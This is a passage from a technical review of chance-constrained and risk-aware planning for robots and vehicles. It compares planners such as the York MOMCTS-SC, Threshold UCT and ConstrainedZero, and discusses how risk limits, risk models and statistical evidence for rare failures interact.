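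Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be near the favourable end, and note that the loss is very small when failures are independent and limits are low. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), however, describes the bound as quite conservative in practice, even with the best shares. The difference depends largely on how failures overlap. A car that has drifted towards a wall at one step is likely to be near it at the next, so with short time steps the bound can count almost the same event many times.

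The chance-constrained planner in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) uses logarithms to turn products of probabilities into sums that a shortest-path search can handle. If failures are independent, the exact mission risk is one minus the product of the chances of surviving each step. In the racing example, using this formula would raise each equal share of the allowed risk only from 0.01 to 0.01005 per cent.

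Uncertainty about the shape of the distribution can have a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues sometimes use Cantelli's inequality, which requires only a mean and a variance σ². With a margin m, the failure probability is at most σ² ÷ (σ² + m²). To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.01 per cent at one step, the racing car would need a margin of about 10 metres instead of 37 cm. The wider margin protects against distributions with much heavier tails than the normal, but few roads are wide enough for it. Wang and colleagues use tighter inequalities when they know more about the distribution's shape.

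### Running several planners at once

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) reports a large gap between the risk limit and the risk of the resulting plans. A robot moving among simulated pedestrians was allowed a collision probability of up to 5 per cent per step. With six pedestrians, the highest collision probability in its plans was 0.94 per cent. The planner sampled possible pedestrian movements and looked for a path that avoided all the samples, which often made it more cautious than the limit required.

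The solution runs three planners in parallel, with nominal limits of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. A separate calculation estimates the collision probability of each finished plan. The robot follows the least cautious plan whose estimate is below 5 per cent, and brakes if none qualifies. The table gives the results of 100 simulations with ten pedestrians. "Freezing" means the robot stood still for more than two seconds.

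| Planner | Highest estimated risk | Journey time | Freezing | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit | 2.1% | 18.9 s | 21% | 0% |
| 10% limit | 6.4% | 18.0 s | 18% | 2% |
| 20% limit | 11.1% | 16.4 s | 8% | 3% |
| All three in parallel | 4.5% | 16.7 s | 10% | 0% |

The combined method was almost as fast as the planner with the 20 per cent limit, and its estimated risk stayed below 5 per cent. In a harder test, where pedestrians could suddenly turn, it had two collisions in 100 runs, compared with one for the 5 per cent planner and eight for the 20 per cent planner. A difference of one collision is too small to show whether the combined method or the 5 per cent planner is safer.

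The risk estimate in these tests is the highest probability of hitting any one pedestrian at any one step. It does not add up the risk from ten pedestrians over a whole journey, so a robot that stays below 5 per cent on this measure could have a much higher chance of a collision before it arrives. The method uses more of the risk allowed at each step, but it does not limit the total risk over the mission.

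### No credit for extra safety

Even if risk is calculated exactly, a hard constraint does not make the planner prefer the safer of two plans that both meet the limit. With a limit of 10 per million, the delivery company's planner chooses plan D, with a risk of 9 per million, over plan C, with a risk of 3 per million, because D costs £1 less.

Over a million missions, the company would save £1 million and should expect six more deaths. That is about £167,000 per life, far below the York paper's £5 million. But once a plan is within the limit, its risk no longer affects the choice. The limit does exclude E, and would do so even if E cost nothing.

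The result can also depend heavily on the exact limit. At 9 per million the planner chooses D, while at 8.9 it chooses C, which cuts the risk by two-thirds for £1 more. Raising the limit from 9 to 11 has no effect.

In some problems, a planner can even lower its cost by choosing to fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One has no cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required chance of success is 25 per cent, the lowest-cost policy picks each action with equal probability. It succeeds exactly 25 per cent of the time, and on half its runs it takes the action that is certain to fail, because that action has no cost.

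The same thing happened with a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of 0.6. The standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Schmid and colleagues changed the objective to count only the cost of successful runs, since the battery use of a crashed drone hardly matters. The average cost of those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulations. With this change, a policy can no longer lower its average cost by failing, but the objective still doesn't reward it for being safer than required. In the two-action example, a policy that always tries and succeeds half the time scores the same as the coin toss.

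These examples allow far more failure than a safety regulator would. Under a limit of ten failures per million runs, a policy could fail deliberately so rarely that the saving would usually be negligible.

### Why the best policy may be random

Plan D leaves one unit of the permitted risk unused. A company that may choose its plan at random can use the whole limit and pay much less. Let x be the probability of choosing each plan. The planner then has to

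minimise 100x(A) + 97x(B) + 85x(C) + 84x(D) + 30x(E)

subject to x(A) + 2x(B) + 3x(C) + 9x(D) + 12x(E) ≤ 10

with probabilities that add up to 1. The solution is the mixture of C and E mentioned earlier, with E on seven missions out of nine and C on the other two. The average risk is (7 × 12 + 2 × 3) ÷ 9, which is exactly 10, and the average cost is about £42, half the price of D.

Most missions would therefore use E, which exceeds the limit on its own. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the limit applies before or after the random choice. Before the choice, the chance of a death on the next mission is 10 per million. Once E is chosen, the people below face a risk of 12 per million, and the lower risk on another mission does not help them. If the limit is meant to protect the people exposed to each flight, it has to apply to the plan actually flown, and the planner again has to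 choose D.

Randomisation also makes the calculation easier. The problem above is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large. If every x must be either 0 or 1, the planner has to search through combinations of choices. This is easy with five plans, but Alyassi and Khonji note that the problem is NP-hard for policies with many states, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They solve the linear program first, then pick one action for each state at random, using the probabilities in the solution. A single draw meets the limit only on average, just as a single draw between C and E would usually give E. Their algorithm therefore repeats the draw until it finds a fixed policy that meets the limit itself.

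### A search for risk-constrained policies

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the linear-programming approach to problems too large to solve in full. Their algorithm, RAlph, borrows from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games by combining tree search with learned predictions. At each move, RAlph

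1. simulates possible futures and builds a tree of the states they reach;
2. uses a learned predictor to estimate the future reward and risk at the ends of the branches;
3. solves a linear program over the tree to find the action probabilities with the highest expected reward within the risk limit;
4. draws an action from those probabilities, observes the result and recalculates how much risk remains available.

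The researchers tested the method on mazes in which a robot collects gold and may be destroyed by traps. In the smallest maze, risk limits of 0, 10 and 25 per cent led to average rewards of 40, 46.8 and 52.4, and the robot was destroyed in 0, 9.4 and 19.6 per cent of runs. In the largest maze, which had about 6.5 million states, a limit of 10 per cent led to a reward of 1,311 and a failure rate of 6.2 per cent, while a limit of zero led to a reward of 1,270 and no failures. Published results for an earlier method with formal guarantees covered at most 752 states.

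RAlph gives up such guarantees, because its predictor may be wrong. Without them, a planner can far exceed its risk limit, as an older search method with no learned predictor did when the researchers ran it for comparison. In a maze with 1,136 states and a risk limit of 10 per cent, that method lost the robot in 65 per cent of runs. With five times as many simulations per move, it still lost the robot in 41 per cent, while RAlph's figure was 0.1 per cent. The older method had the same constraint as RAlph but could not search well enough to find a policy that met it.

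A risk limit of zero can also produce strange behaviour. In one maze, the robot could not move directly towards the gold without risking a slip into a trap. After some tuning, RAlph found the only safe method, which was to circle through four squares until a random slip carried the robot past the danger.

### When no policy meets the limit

If the delivery company lowered its limit to 0.5 per million, none of the five plans would pass, so the constrained problem would have no solution. Minimising cost would give the planner no guidance on what to do instead.

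A planner can reject a route that meets its risk limit because it overestimates the risk. Suppose the safest available route has a 0.02 per cent chance of failure at each of 100 steps. The union bound adds these up to get 2 per cent, so a planner with a limit of 1 per cent rejects the route. But if all the failures have the same cause, the true risk is only 0.02 per cent. Brázdil and colleagues likewise warn that their linear program may have no solution because the risk estimates are too pessimistic.

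Their algorithm responds by raising the limit to the lowest risk it can find in the search tree and solving the problem again. For the delivery company, this would select plan A, which has twice the permitted risk. The rule always produces an answer, but the limit is no longer hard. The company may prefer to cancel the mission and lose the £150.

Cancelling is easy before departure, but a vehicle already in motion needs some other safe action. Mustafa and colleagues' robot brakes as hard as it can. Hard braking is reasonable at walking pace among pedestrians, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway creates a new hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

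It is therefore useful to know before departure whether the limit is achievable. Schmid and colleagues point out that a planner can check this by computing the safest possible policy. If even that policy exceeds the limit, no other will meet it. This check minimises risk, so the planner needs risk as an objective even when the final choice uses it only as a constraint.

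## One risk model in both roles

The York planner uses risk as both an objective and a constraint in the same search. Eastwood and colleagues named it MOMCTS-SC, for Multi-Objective Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Safety Critical Applications. It adapts the method from Wang and Sebag's *Multi-objective Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2012) and adds partial observation and separate models of risk.

### Monte Carlo tree search

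Monte Carlo tree search explores possible futures by simulating one run after another and storing the results in a tree. The root is the present situation, and the branches are actions and their outcomes. Each iteration has four stages:

1. Selection: the search moves down the existing tree, choosing the most promising action at each node.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a node with actions still to try, it adds one of them to the tree.
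3. Simulation: it plays out the rest of the run, usually with random actions.
4. Backpropagation: it passes the result back up and updates the average and the visit count of every node on the way.

The usual selection rule, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

r̄(a) + c √(ln n ÷ n(a))

where r̄(a) is the average reward from action a so far, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, n is the number of visits to the node, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose c is 1 and a node has had 100 visits. An action with 90 visits and an average reward of 0.6 scores 0.83, while one with 10 visits and an average of 0.5 scores 1.18. The search therefore tries the second action again, although its average is lower.

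MOMCTS-SC handles uncertainty about the robot's state in the same way as POMCP, a search method that Silver and Veness published in 2010. Because the true state is unknown, POMCP starts each simulation from a possible state, or particle, drawn from the belief (*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, 2026). The particles that reach a later node serve as the belief there. For example, 1,000 particles could represent the corridor robot's belief of (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450), with 100 in square 1 and 450 each in squares 2 and 4. The York planner has separate nodes for actions and observations, and stores particles only at the observation nodes.

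### Searching for a whole Pareto front

UCT ranks actions by a single number, but the York planner has a list of costs for each action. Wang and Sebag replaced the UCT score with one based on hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible outcomes a set of policies dominates.

With two objectives, hypervolume is an area. Suppose a chart plots the five delivery plans by risk and cost. The user chooses a reference point worse than every plan, such as a risk of 15 and a cost of £120. The hypervolume is the area of all points that have lower risk and cost than the reference point, but at least as much of both as one of the plans. For the five plans it is 631. Removing E would reduce it by 162, removing C by 72 and removing A by 20.

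Removing B or D would reduce the area by only 3, which is enough for the search to keep them, whereas a weighted sum never selects either plan. A sixth plan with a risk of 4 and a cost of £90 would add nothing, because C is both safer and cheaper. Raising the reference point's cost from £120 to £200 would increase A's contribution to the area from 20 to 100.

At each node, the planner optimistically estimates the costs each branch could lead to. It then follows the branch whose estimate would add most to the front found so far. One search can return many policies, and the company does not have to decide beforehand how much weight to give risk.

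### Process, mode and risk models

Eastwood and colleagues use three types of model:

- the process model, a POMDP that predicts the results and costs of actions;
- the mode model, which estimates what kind of operation the system is engaged in;
- one or more risk models, which estimate the chance of being in particular hazardous states and assign a severity to each.

In Gleirscher's example of a car airbag, the risk depends on the car's mode. An airbag that opens by mistake can injure and distract a person who is driving, but if the car is driving itself, only the injury matters. In a collision, the danger is that the airbag fails to open. A York-type planner could have a risk model for each case.

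After each action and observation, the planner updates the mode model first. It then switches on the risk models that apply to the new mode, switches off the others and updates the active ones. A newly active risk model needs an initial belief. The designer can fix this belief in advance for each change of mode, as Eastwood and colleagues did in their example, or the planner can work it out from earlier observations. Eastwood and colleagues also suggest starting the model in an "uncertainty" state and adding an objective that rewards the planner for checking its sensors.

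The mode and risk models are hidden Markov models, which estimate an unseen state from observations but do not choose actions. The designer derives them from the process model by merging states that do not need to be distinguished. In the York grid example, a risk model needs only three states: normal, near the cliff edge and at the cliff edge. The designer must also convert the process model's actions, observations and probabilities to fit the smaller models.

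The smaller models can be updated exactly because they are quick to update, while the planner uses approximations for the larger process model. Engineers can also check the safety information without searching through performance details. But separate models can be inconsistent with each other, and Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that deriving compatible ones is a difficult problem in itself.

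Gleirscher later proposed a systematic way to build risk models from "risk factors". Each factor divides the states of the process into safe, risky and unlabelled regions, and records the events that lead from one region to another. This helps engineers list hazards and see how they depend on each other, but the method is qualitative and does not supply the probabilities that a numerical limit requires.

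### One iteration of the York planner

In each iteration, MOMCTS-SC does the following:

1. It draws a possible state from the belief at the root.
2. It moves down the tree by the hypervolume rule until it reaches a node where it should add an action. The number of actions it may try at a node grows with the number of visits.
3. It takes the least visited action at that node and updates the mode model and the active risk models as if the system had taken it. If the action is too dangerous, the planner deletes it and checks the next one.
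4. It simulates a run that starts with the admissible action and adds up the costs.
5. It compares the total with the Pareto front. If no entry dominates the total, the planner adds it to the front and removes any entries that it dominates.
6. It adds the new action and observation to the tree, stores the updated mode and risk models there, and updates the node with the run's costs and the risk model's estimate.

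Risk is a constraint in step 3 and an objective in step 6, and both steps use figures from the same risk models. If each delivery plan were a single action, the check would remove E, the search would keep A, B, C and D, and the ALARP rule would determine which of those four to use.

The pseudocode leaves some doubt about the risk model's second role. The text describes the model's estimate as one of the objectives, but the pseudocode updates the front in step 5, before it uses the estimate in step 6, and does not show how the estimate reaches the front.

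### The Cliff World experiments

Eastwood and colleagues tested the planner on a four-by-four grid called Cliff World. A robot has to travel from S to G without falling off the cliff squares, C.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| | V | V | |
| | V | V | |
| | V | V | |
| S | C | C | G |

The robot can slip when it leaves a square marked V. If it slips while moving right, it moves one square diagonally, down and to the right. The planner ran 100,000 simulations in each of three tests.

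| Slip probability | Risk model | Policy reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | A safe route, with alternatives in case of slips |
| One in a million | No | Up, right, right, right, down |
| One in a million | Yes | Up, up, right, right, right, down, down |

In the last two tests, the acceptable risk of falling was 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. With the risk model, the robot stayed one square further from the cliff than without it, and needed seven moves instead of five.

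The paper does not give the risk of either route, but both risks can be calculated from the rules if slips are independent. On the edge route, the robot falls if it slips while leaving column 2, because the diagonal move takes it onto the cliff square in column 3. A slip while leaving column 3 takes it to the goal. The risk of the edge route is therefore 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times the acceptable level.

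On the upper route, a slip from column 2 leaves the robot above the cliff in column 3. If it slips again while moving right, it lands on the goal, so under these rules it can't fall. If slips instead took the robot straight down, it could fall from two places on the edge route, for a risk of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A fall from the upper route would take two slips, which could happen in three ways, for a risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹². With either kind of slip, the upper route is well within the limit and the edge route is well outside it.

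When the slip probability is 0.5, about half of all simulated attempts at the dangerous move end in a fall, so the planner soon learns to avoid it. When the slip probability is one in a million, the planner would need about three million attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall. A single fall in 100,000 attempts would give an estimated risk of 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too high. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a route's risk is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million runs without a fall. The risk model avoids this problem by calculating the probability of a fall directly from the probability of a slip.

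### A limit on actions is not a limit on policies

The York paper describes risk as a constraint on which policies are acceptably safe, but its algorithm checks each action separately. The risks can therefore add up, as they can under any per-step limit. A route of 200 moves, each with a 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ risk of a fatal fall, would pass every check with a total risk of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly twice that of the cliff-edge route the planner rejected.

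The check can also be too strict, because it ignores how likely the robot is to need an action. An action with a risk of 10⁻⁶ adds only 10⁻¹² to the risk of a policy that uses it only after a one-in-a-million slip, but the check would still delete it. If slips took the robot straight down, a robot that had slipped to the cliff edge would face a 10⁻⁶ risk whichever way it moved, so the check would forbid every move away from the edge.

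It is also unclear whether the check covers every move in a simulation. The pseudocode tests the action that starts the simulation but shows no test for later moves. The simulation could therefore add its result to the front even if some of those moves would have failed the check.

### Lucky runs and limited evidence

The planner adds results from single runs to the front, and these may be much better than the policy's average. With a slip probability of 0.5, the edge route ends in a fall half the time. But if the robot leaves column 2 safely and then slips from column 3, it reaches the goal in four moves, while every run on the safer upper route takes at least five. If the front recorded only the moves and falls in each run, that four-move run would replace every result from the upper route.

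The reported policy for this case was safe, so the program may do something that the pseudocode omits. Eastwood and colleagues describe this policy as one of those in the solution set and do not show the others. A separate risk model would correct the risk estimate for a lucky run, but the run's cost would still come from a single simulation.

The experiments cover one small grid and report one policy for each case. They include no repeated trials, running times or comparison with another planner. Eastwood and colleagues also designed the risk model by hand, and they note that the dangerous squares in this problem are easy to identify.

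The tests provide little evidence about risk as an objective. Once the constraint rules out the edge squares, the robot can cross by the second row from the top in seven moves or by the top row in nine. Neither route can lead to a fall under the diagonal rule, so taking the longer one would not reduce risk. The third test therefore shows that the constraint works, but it does not show the planner trading risk against the number of moves within the limit.

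### Planning with the whole distribution of outcomes

Several recent planners use better measures of risk in tree search. The algorithms in *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) store the distribution of outcomes for each action and choose actions by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which they reapply at each stage of the plan. The bound on their error is proportional to 1/√n for n simulations, so halving the bound takes four times as many simulations.

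*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) proves that its search converges to the best value of the entropic risk measure, which uses an exponential function to give bad outcomes extra weight. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) includes CVaR in the UCT rule and adds a correction for small samples. It reports lower risk and higher average returns in driving simulations than existing risk-sensitive methods.

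These methods address the information lost by averaging. But choosing actions by a better risk measure does not by itself produce a Pareto front of cost and risk or limit the failure probability of the whole policy.

### Keeping the trade-offs at every node

To apply a limit to a whole policy, the planner must know what choices will be available after each possible outcome. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) points out that Wang and Sebag's method keeps only one front, at the root, and so cannot represent trade-offs that arise later. Several later methods kept a front at every node but assumed that each action had only one possible result. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) introduced a method for uncertain outcomes.

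Suppose a delivery drone has a 90 per cent chance of calm weather and a 10 per cent chance of wind. In calm weather it flies fast, at a cost of £30 and a risk of 2 deaths per million missions. In wind it can either fly fast, for £30 and a risk of 100, or slowly, for £80 and a risk of 10. The planner weights each outcome by its probability and gets two policies:

- flying fast in all weather costs £30 and has a risk of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8;
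- flying slowly in wind costs 0.9 × £30 + 0.1 × £80 = £35 and has a risk of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8.

With a limit of 10, only the second policy is acceptable. A single calm flight cannot make the first policy look safe, because the calculation includes the risk of flying in wind.

This calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many outcomes and policies. To save time, Lu and colleagues keep every result that is achievable under at least one outcome, without weighting by probability. In the drone example, their planner would keep only the calm-weather result of £30 and a risk of 2, which understates both the cost and the risk of the safer policy. They use this shortcut to design workflows for language models, where they set no safety limit. In a safety planner, it would bring back the problem of lucky runs.

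### Later planners with a limit on the whole policy

*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) and *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (Vielmetti, Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) introduce planners that combine a search over trade-offs with a limit on the whole policy. The second paper presents two versions, of which SMO-SST performed better.

| | MOMCTS-SC | Threshold UCT | SMO-SST |
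|---|---|---|---|
| The limit applies to | One action | The whole policy | The whole policy |
| Results come from | Single runs | Averages over outcomes | Up to 256 runs per candidate |
| Looks for policies safer than the limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk estimates come from | A separate risk model | Known probabilities or simulations | Simulations |

Threshold UCT stores a curve at every node showing the best combinations of reward and expected harm or damage (called "cost"). It updates these curves with the same kind of weighted average as in the drone example. As in the mixture of plans C and E, the planner can choose at random between an option below the limit and one above it, so that the expected harm equals the limit. In the drone example, it would fly fast on 80 per cent of windy missions, with an average risk of exactly 10 and an average price of £31. It could reduce the risk to 2.8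 for £4 more, but it gets no reward for keeping the risk below the limit.

Kurečka and colleagues tested Threshold UCT far more thoroughly than the York planner was tested. They used 192 mazes with gold and traps, and a map of Manhattan on which a vehicle answers maintenance requests, and ran 300 trials of each of about 4,000 configurations. On the larger problems with a risk limit above zero, Threshold UCT met the limit in 80 to 100 per cent of cases. RAMCP, an earlier method that ignores the limit while building its search tree, met it in at most half.

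CC-POMCP, which searches with an adjustable weight on cost, often met the limit by being extremely cautious. In Manhattan it refused almost all the requests and earned as little as a tenth of Threshold UCT's reward. Threshold UCT's average cost was within the limit in about 74 per cent of the Manhattan configurations, and it passed a looser test, which allowed the expected cost to exceed the limit by 0.05, in all of them. In the mazes where a trap can destroy the robot, the same allowance raises the permitted probability of failure by five percentage points, which is far too much for a safety limit like York's.

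The planner of Vielmetti and colleagues is closer to the York design, because it minimises both cost and failure probability and rejects any policy whose risk exceeds a limit. In their simulations, a vehicle has to cross an area with eight installations that may fire homing projectiles when it comes near. The planner builds a policy from a series of controllers that respond to the projectiles. It starts with 256 simulated copies of the vehicle and, each time it adds a controller, counts how many have failed.

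The planner counts the failures in 256 runs of a policy, calculates the highest failure probability consistent with that count at 95 per cent confidence, and rejects the policy if this exceeds the limit. Even with no failures, the upper bound is about 1.2 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent limit used in the experiments. Confirming a risk of 10⁻⁸ in this way would take about 300 million runs for every candidate policy.

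The first version, SMO-RRT, keeps every policy that passes. SMO-SST also removes candidates that are worse than others nearby. Over ten trials, the lowest risk and cost found averaged 14 per cent and 113 with SMO-SST, compared with 32 per cent and 171 with SMO-RRT. But SMO-SST compares candidates by the vehicle's average position and ignores the projectiles, so it can discard a good policy. It therefore lacks SMO-RRT's guarantee of eventually finding a solution if one exists with some margin.

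A policy whose true risk exceeds the limit can still pass by chance. The 95 per cent confidence applies to a single policy chosen in advance, but the planner runs for 200,000 iterations. If 1,000 candidates had a true risk just above the limit, about 50 could pass. Vielmetti and colleagues guard against this by testing the final policies in 1,000 new simulations.

Neither planner has a separate risk model like York's. Threshold UCT can use exact transition probabilities, which would let it include the risk of a one-in-a-million slip even if the slip never occurs in its samples. If it has only a simulator, it estimates the probabilities from sampled outcomes, which probably won't include the slip.

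A York-style risk model could supply the planner's missing figures, though neither paper tests this combination. The planner would take the failure probability of each action from the risk model, weight it by the chance of reaching that action, and compare the total with the limit. In Cliff World with straight-down slips, it would still reject the edge route, with a total of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and accept the upper route, with a total of 3 × 10⁻¹². It would also still let a robot that had slipped to the edge move away.

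## How accurate the risk model must be

A planner that both minimises and limits risk needs a risk figure for every plan it considers. Eastwood and colleagues call their models adequate if the resulting decisions have an acceptable level of risk. They require the risk model's values to be "exact or pessimistic" relative to the real process. The mode model must also be accurate enough to switch on the right risk models, and both must be consistent with the process model. They leave the question of how engineers could verify these requirements to future work.

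### One error, two effects

Pessimistic estimates are enough for a constraint, because if no estimate is below the true risk, every plan that passes the limit is within it. Ranking plans by risk also requires the estimates to put them in the right order. Suppose the risk model estimates delivery plan C's risk at 10 per million instead of 3, but is right about the other four plans. D, at 9, appears both safer and cheaper than C, so the planner drops C. If it then chooses D, the people below face three times the risk they would have faced under C, because the model overestimated C's risk. Doubling every estimate would at least keep the plans in the right order.

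Optimistic errors do more damage. If the model estimates E's risk at 2 instead of 12, E satisfies the limit. At £30 it also dominates B, C and D, so the planner discards them and keeps only A and E. A separate risk estimate for the limit could still have excluded E, but when the objective and the limit use the same model, the same error affects both.

Using risk as an objective also makes smaller errors matter. In a planner that only limits risk, estimating D's risk as 1 instead of 9 changes nothing, because D is within the limit either way. If the planner also minimises risk, the same error makes D dominate A, B and C.

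### Evidence for rare events

Engineers can check an estimate by running trials. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 10⁻⁸, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when p is 10⁻⁸, which gives the figure mentioned earlier:

n ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁸ ≈ 300 million

A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 474 million.

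*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies this formula to driving. It sets a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles, about half its figure for human drivers, and applies a safety factor of two, which gives a requirement of 844 million failure-free miles. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) cites a RAND Corporation estimate that it would take 11 billion miles, or about 400 years of fleet driving, to show that self-driving cars fail 20 per cent less often than human drivers. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that testing a perception system directly would cost more than €1 trillion, even under its most favourable assumptions.

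These figures assume independent trials. If 300 million simulated runs consist of 300,000 weather patterns, each used 1,000 times, and the weather decides whether a run fails, there are only 300,000 independent trials. They support a claim that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, which is 1,000 times weaker than the claim 300 million independent runs would support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, in a driving scenario, enough prior doubt about independence can leave an assessor with no confidence in a bound, however many tests the vehicle passes.

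A risk model built from smaller parts can need much less evidence. In Cliff World with straight-down slips, a fall from the upper route takes two slips, and its probability is about 3p², where p is now the chance of one slip. This is below 10⁻⁸ if p is below about 5.8 in 100,000, which engineers could show with about 52,000 slip-free moves. But the formula holds only if the slips are independent, and they are not if a wet floor makes both more likely.

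### Rare-event simulation

Causing failures on purpose can also make simulation more efficient. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) starts with a probability distribution, P₀, over traffic conditions. It records a measure of danger for each simulated drive, such as the shortest time to collision, and estimates the probability under P₀ that this measure falls below a threshold. Sampling directly from P₀ is inefficient because almost every drive is uneventful. If the probability is 10⁻⁸, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10 per cent would take about 10 billion drives.

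Importance sampling, a standard technique for such problems, draws conditions from another distribution, Q, in which failures are common. It weights each failure by P₀(x) ÷ Q(x) to correct for having made it more likely. On the Cliff World edge route with diagonal slips, a simulator could raise the slip probability from one in a million to one in ten. Of 100,000 runs, the number the York planner used, about 10,000 would end in a fall. Each fall would have a weight of 10⁻⁵, so the estimated probability would be about 10⁻⁶, the correct value, with a standard error of about 1 per cent.

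The method assumes that P₀ is right. If the floor is really ten times as slippery, the estimate is ten times too low, even though its standard error is small. The method also assumes that the simulator reproduces the relevant physics and that Q covers every way of failing. If Q never produces a child running out from behind a van, those accidents will be missing from the total.

### How search exploits errors

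Even estimates that are right on average become too low when a planner chooses among them. Take 100 plans that each fail at a rate of 2 in 1,000, when the limit is 1 in 1,000. The planner tests each plan 1,000 times and accepts it if it fails no more than once. The chance of this is

0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.998⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.135 + 0.271 = 0.406

so about 41 of the 100 unacceptable plans pass. About 14 show no failures, and a planner that also minimises risk will rank those 14 first.

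Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) stresses that selection causes the bias even when the estimates themselves are unbiased. A larger search makes the problem worse because, with more plans, it is more likely that some will look too favorable by chance.

One remedy is to test the chosen plan again on fresh data. This removes the selection bias, but a bad plan would still pass 41 per cent of the time with another 1,000 runs. With 10,000 new runs and the same limit, it would pass about 1 per cent of the time.

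The planner can also compare the limit with an upper confidence bound, as Vielmetti and colleagues' planner does. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent bound is about 3 in 1,000, so none of the plans passes. A plan would need 2,995 failure-free runs to pass. The 5 per cent chance of error still applies to each plan separately.

To correct for this, the planner can divide the 5 per cent by the number of plans it tries. Each of 100 plans would then need about 7,600 failure-free runs, and each of 200,000 plans about 15,200. The requirement grows slowly with the number of plans, but it would reject many plans that are well within the limit. A plan with a true risk of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would more likely than not fail at least once in 7,600 runs.

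If all the plans use the same transition probabilities, the planner need not correct for every plan. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* instead bounds the uncertainty in each transition and works out how it affects a whole run. This result applies to problems with finitely many states and requires a planning routine that returns a certificate with each answer.

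These statistical corrections do not help if the model itself is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model fits the observed data very well but is biased in a small region, which the optimiser exploits. Splitting the data does not reveal the bias because, with unlimited data, models trained on separate halves are identical and make the same mistake. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) evaluates policies on held-out real outcomes, reweighted to represent what the new policy would have done. For a robot, more runs in the same simulator can correct for luck but cannot expose an error in the simulator.

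### Learning the failure probability

When the dangerous states are hard to list by hand, a planner can learn to estimate risk. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network that takes a summary of the current belief, such as its mean and spread, and outputs which actions look promising, how much reward to expect, and the probability of failure from now on. The method runs many simulated missions and labels each step by whether the mission failed at that step or later. The network learns from these labels, and the improved network guides the next batch of missions.

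During a mission, the planner uses the network in a tree search. For each action it combines the immediate failure probability, p, with the network's estimate of later failure, p′:

F = p + δ(1 − p)p′

The search averages F over its simulations and compares the result with a threshold. With δ = 1, the formula gives the probability of failing now or later if the two events are independent. That assumption is usually harmless or cautious. If p and p′ are both 10 per cent, F is 19 per cent. The true figure would be 10 per cent if one hidden fault caused both failures, and 20 per cent if they never occurred in the same run. A δ below 1 is more worrying because it gives later failures less weight and can make F underestimate the risk.

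Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems. In the first, a robot on a line must stop near a target, but it can locate itself well only near a light some distance away. In the second, an aircraft must avoid an intruder with as few alerts and changes of direction as possible. The third is injecting carbon dioxide underground, where any leak counts as a failure. The table shows the results of 100 runs with an adaptive threshold and with a fixed one. A higher return is better.

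| Problem | Target | Adaptive: failures | Adaptive: return | Fixed: failures | Fixed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a target | 1% | 1% | 13.07 | 66% | 27.47 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 1% | 0% | −0.74 | 3% | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 2.62 | 69% | 6.18 |

The adaptive version matched or beat its target every time, but 100 runs are too few to confirm that it meets the targets. The 95 per cent upper bounds are about 5, 3 and 10 per cent respectively.

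The network's risk estimate was too unreliable to be the only basis for choosing actions. When the planner used only that estimate and looked one step ahead, it failed in 80 per cent of runs on the stopping problem, possibly because it kept choosing actions whose risk the network underestimated.

### Is an adaptive limit still hard?

The adaptive threshold, Δ, starts at the target, Δ₀. Whenever the search updates the risk of an action, it adjusts the threshold:

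- if F is above Δ, it adds η(1 − Δ₀);
- if F is at or below Δ, it subtracts ηΔ₀.

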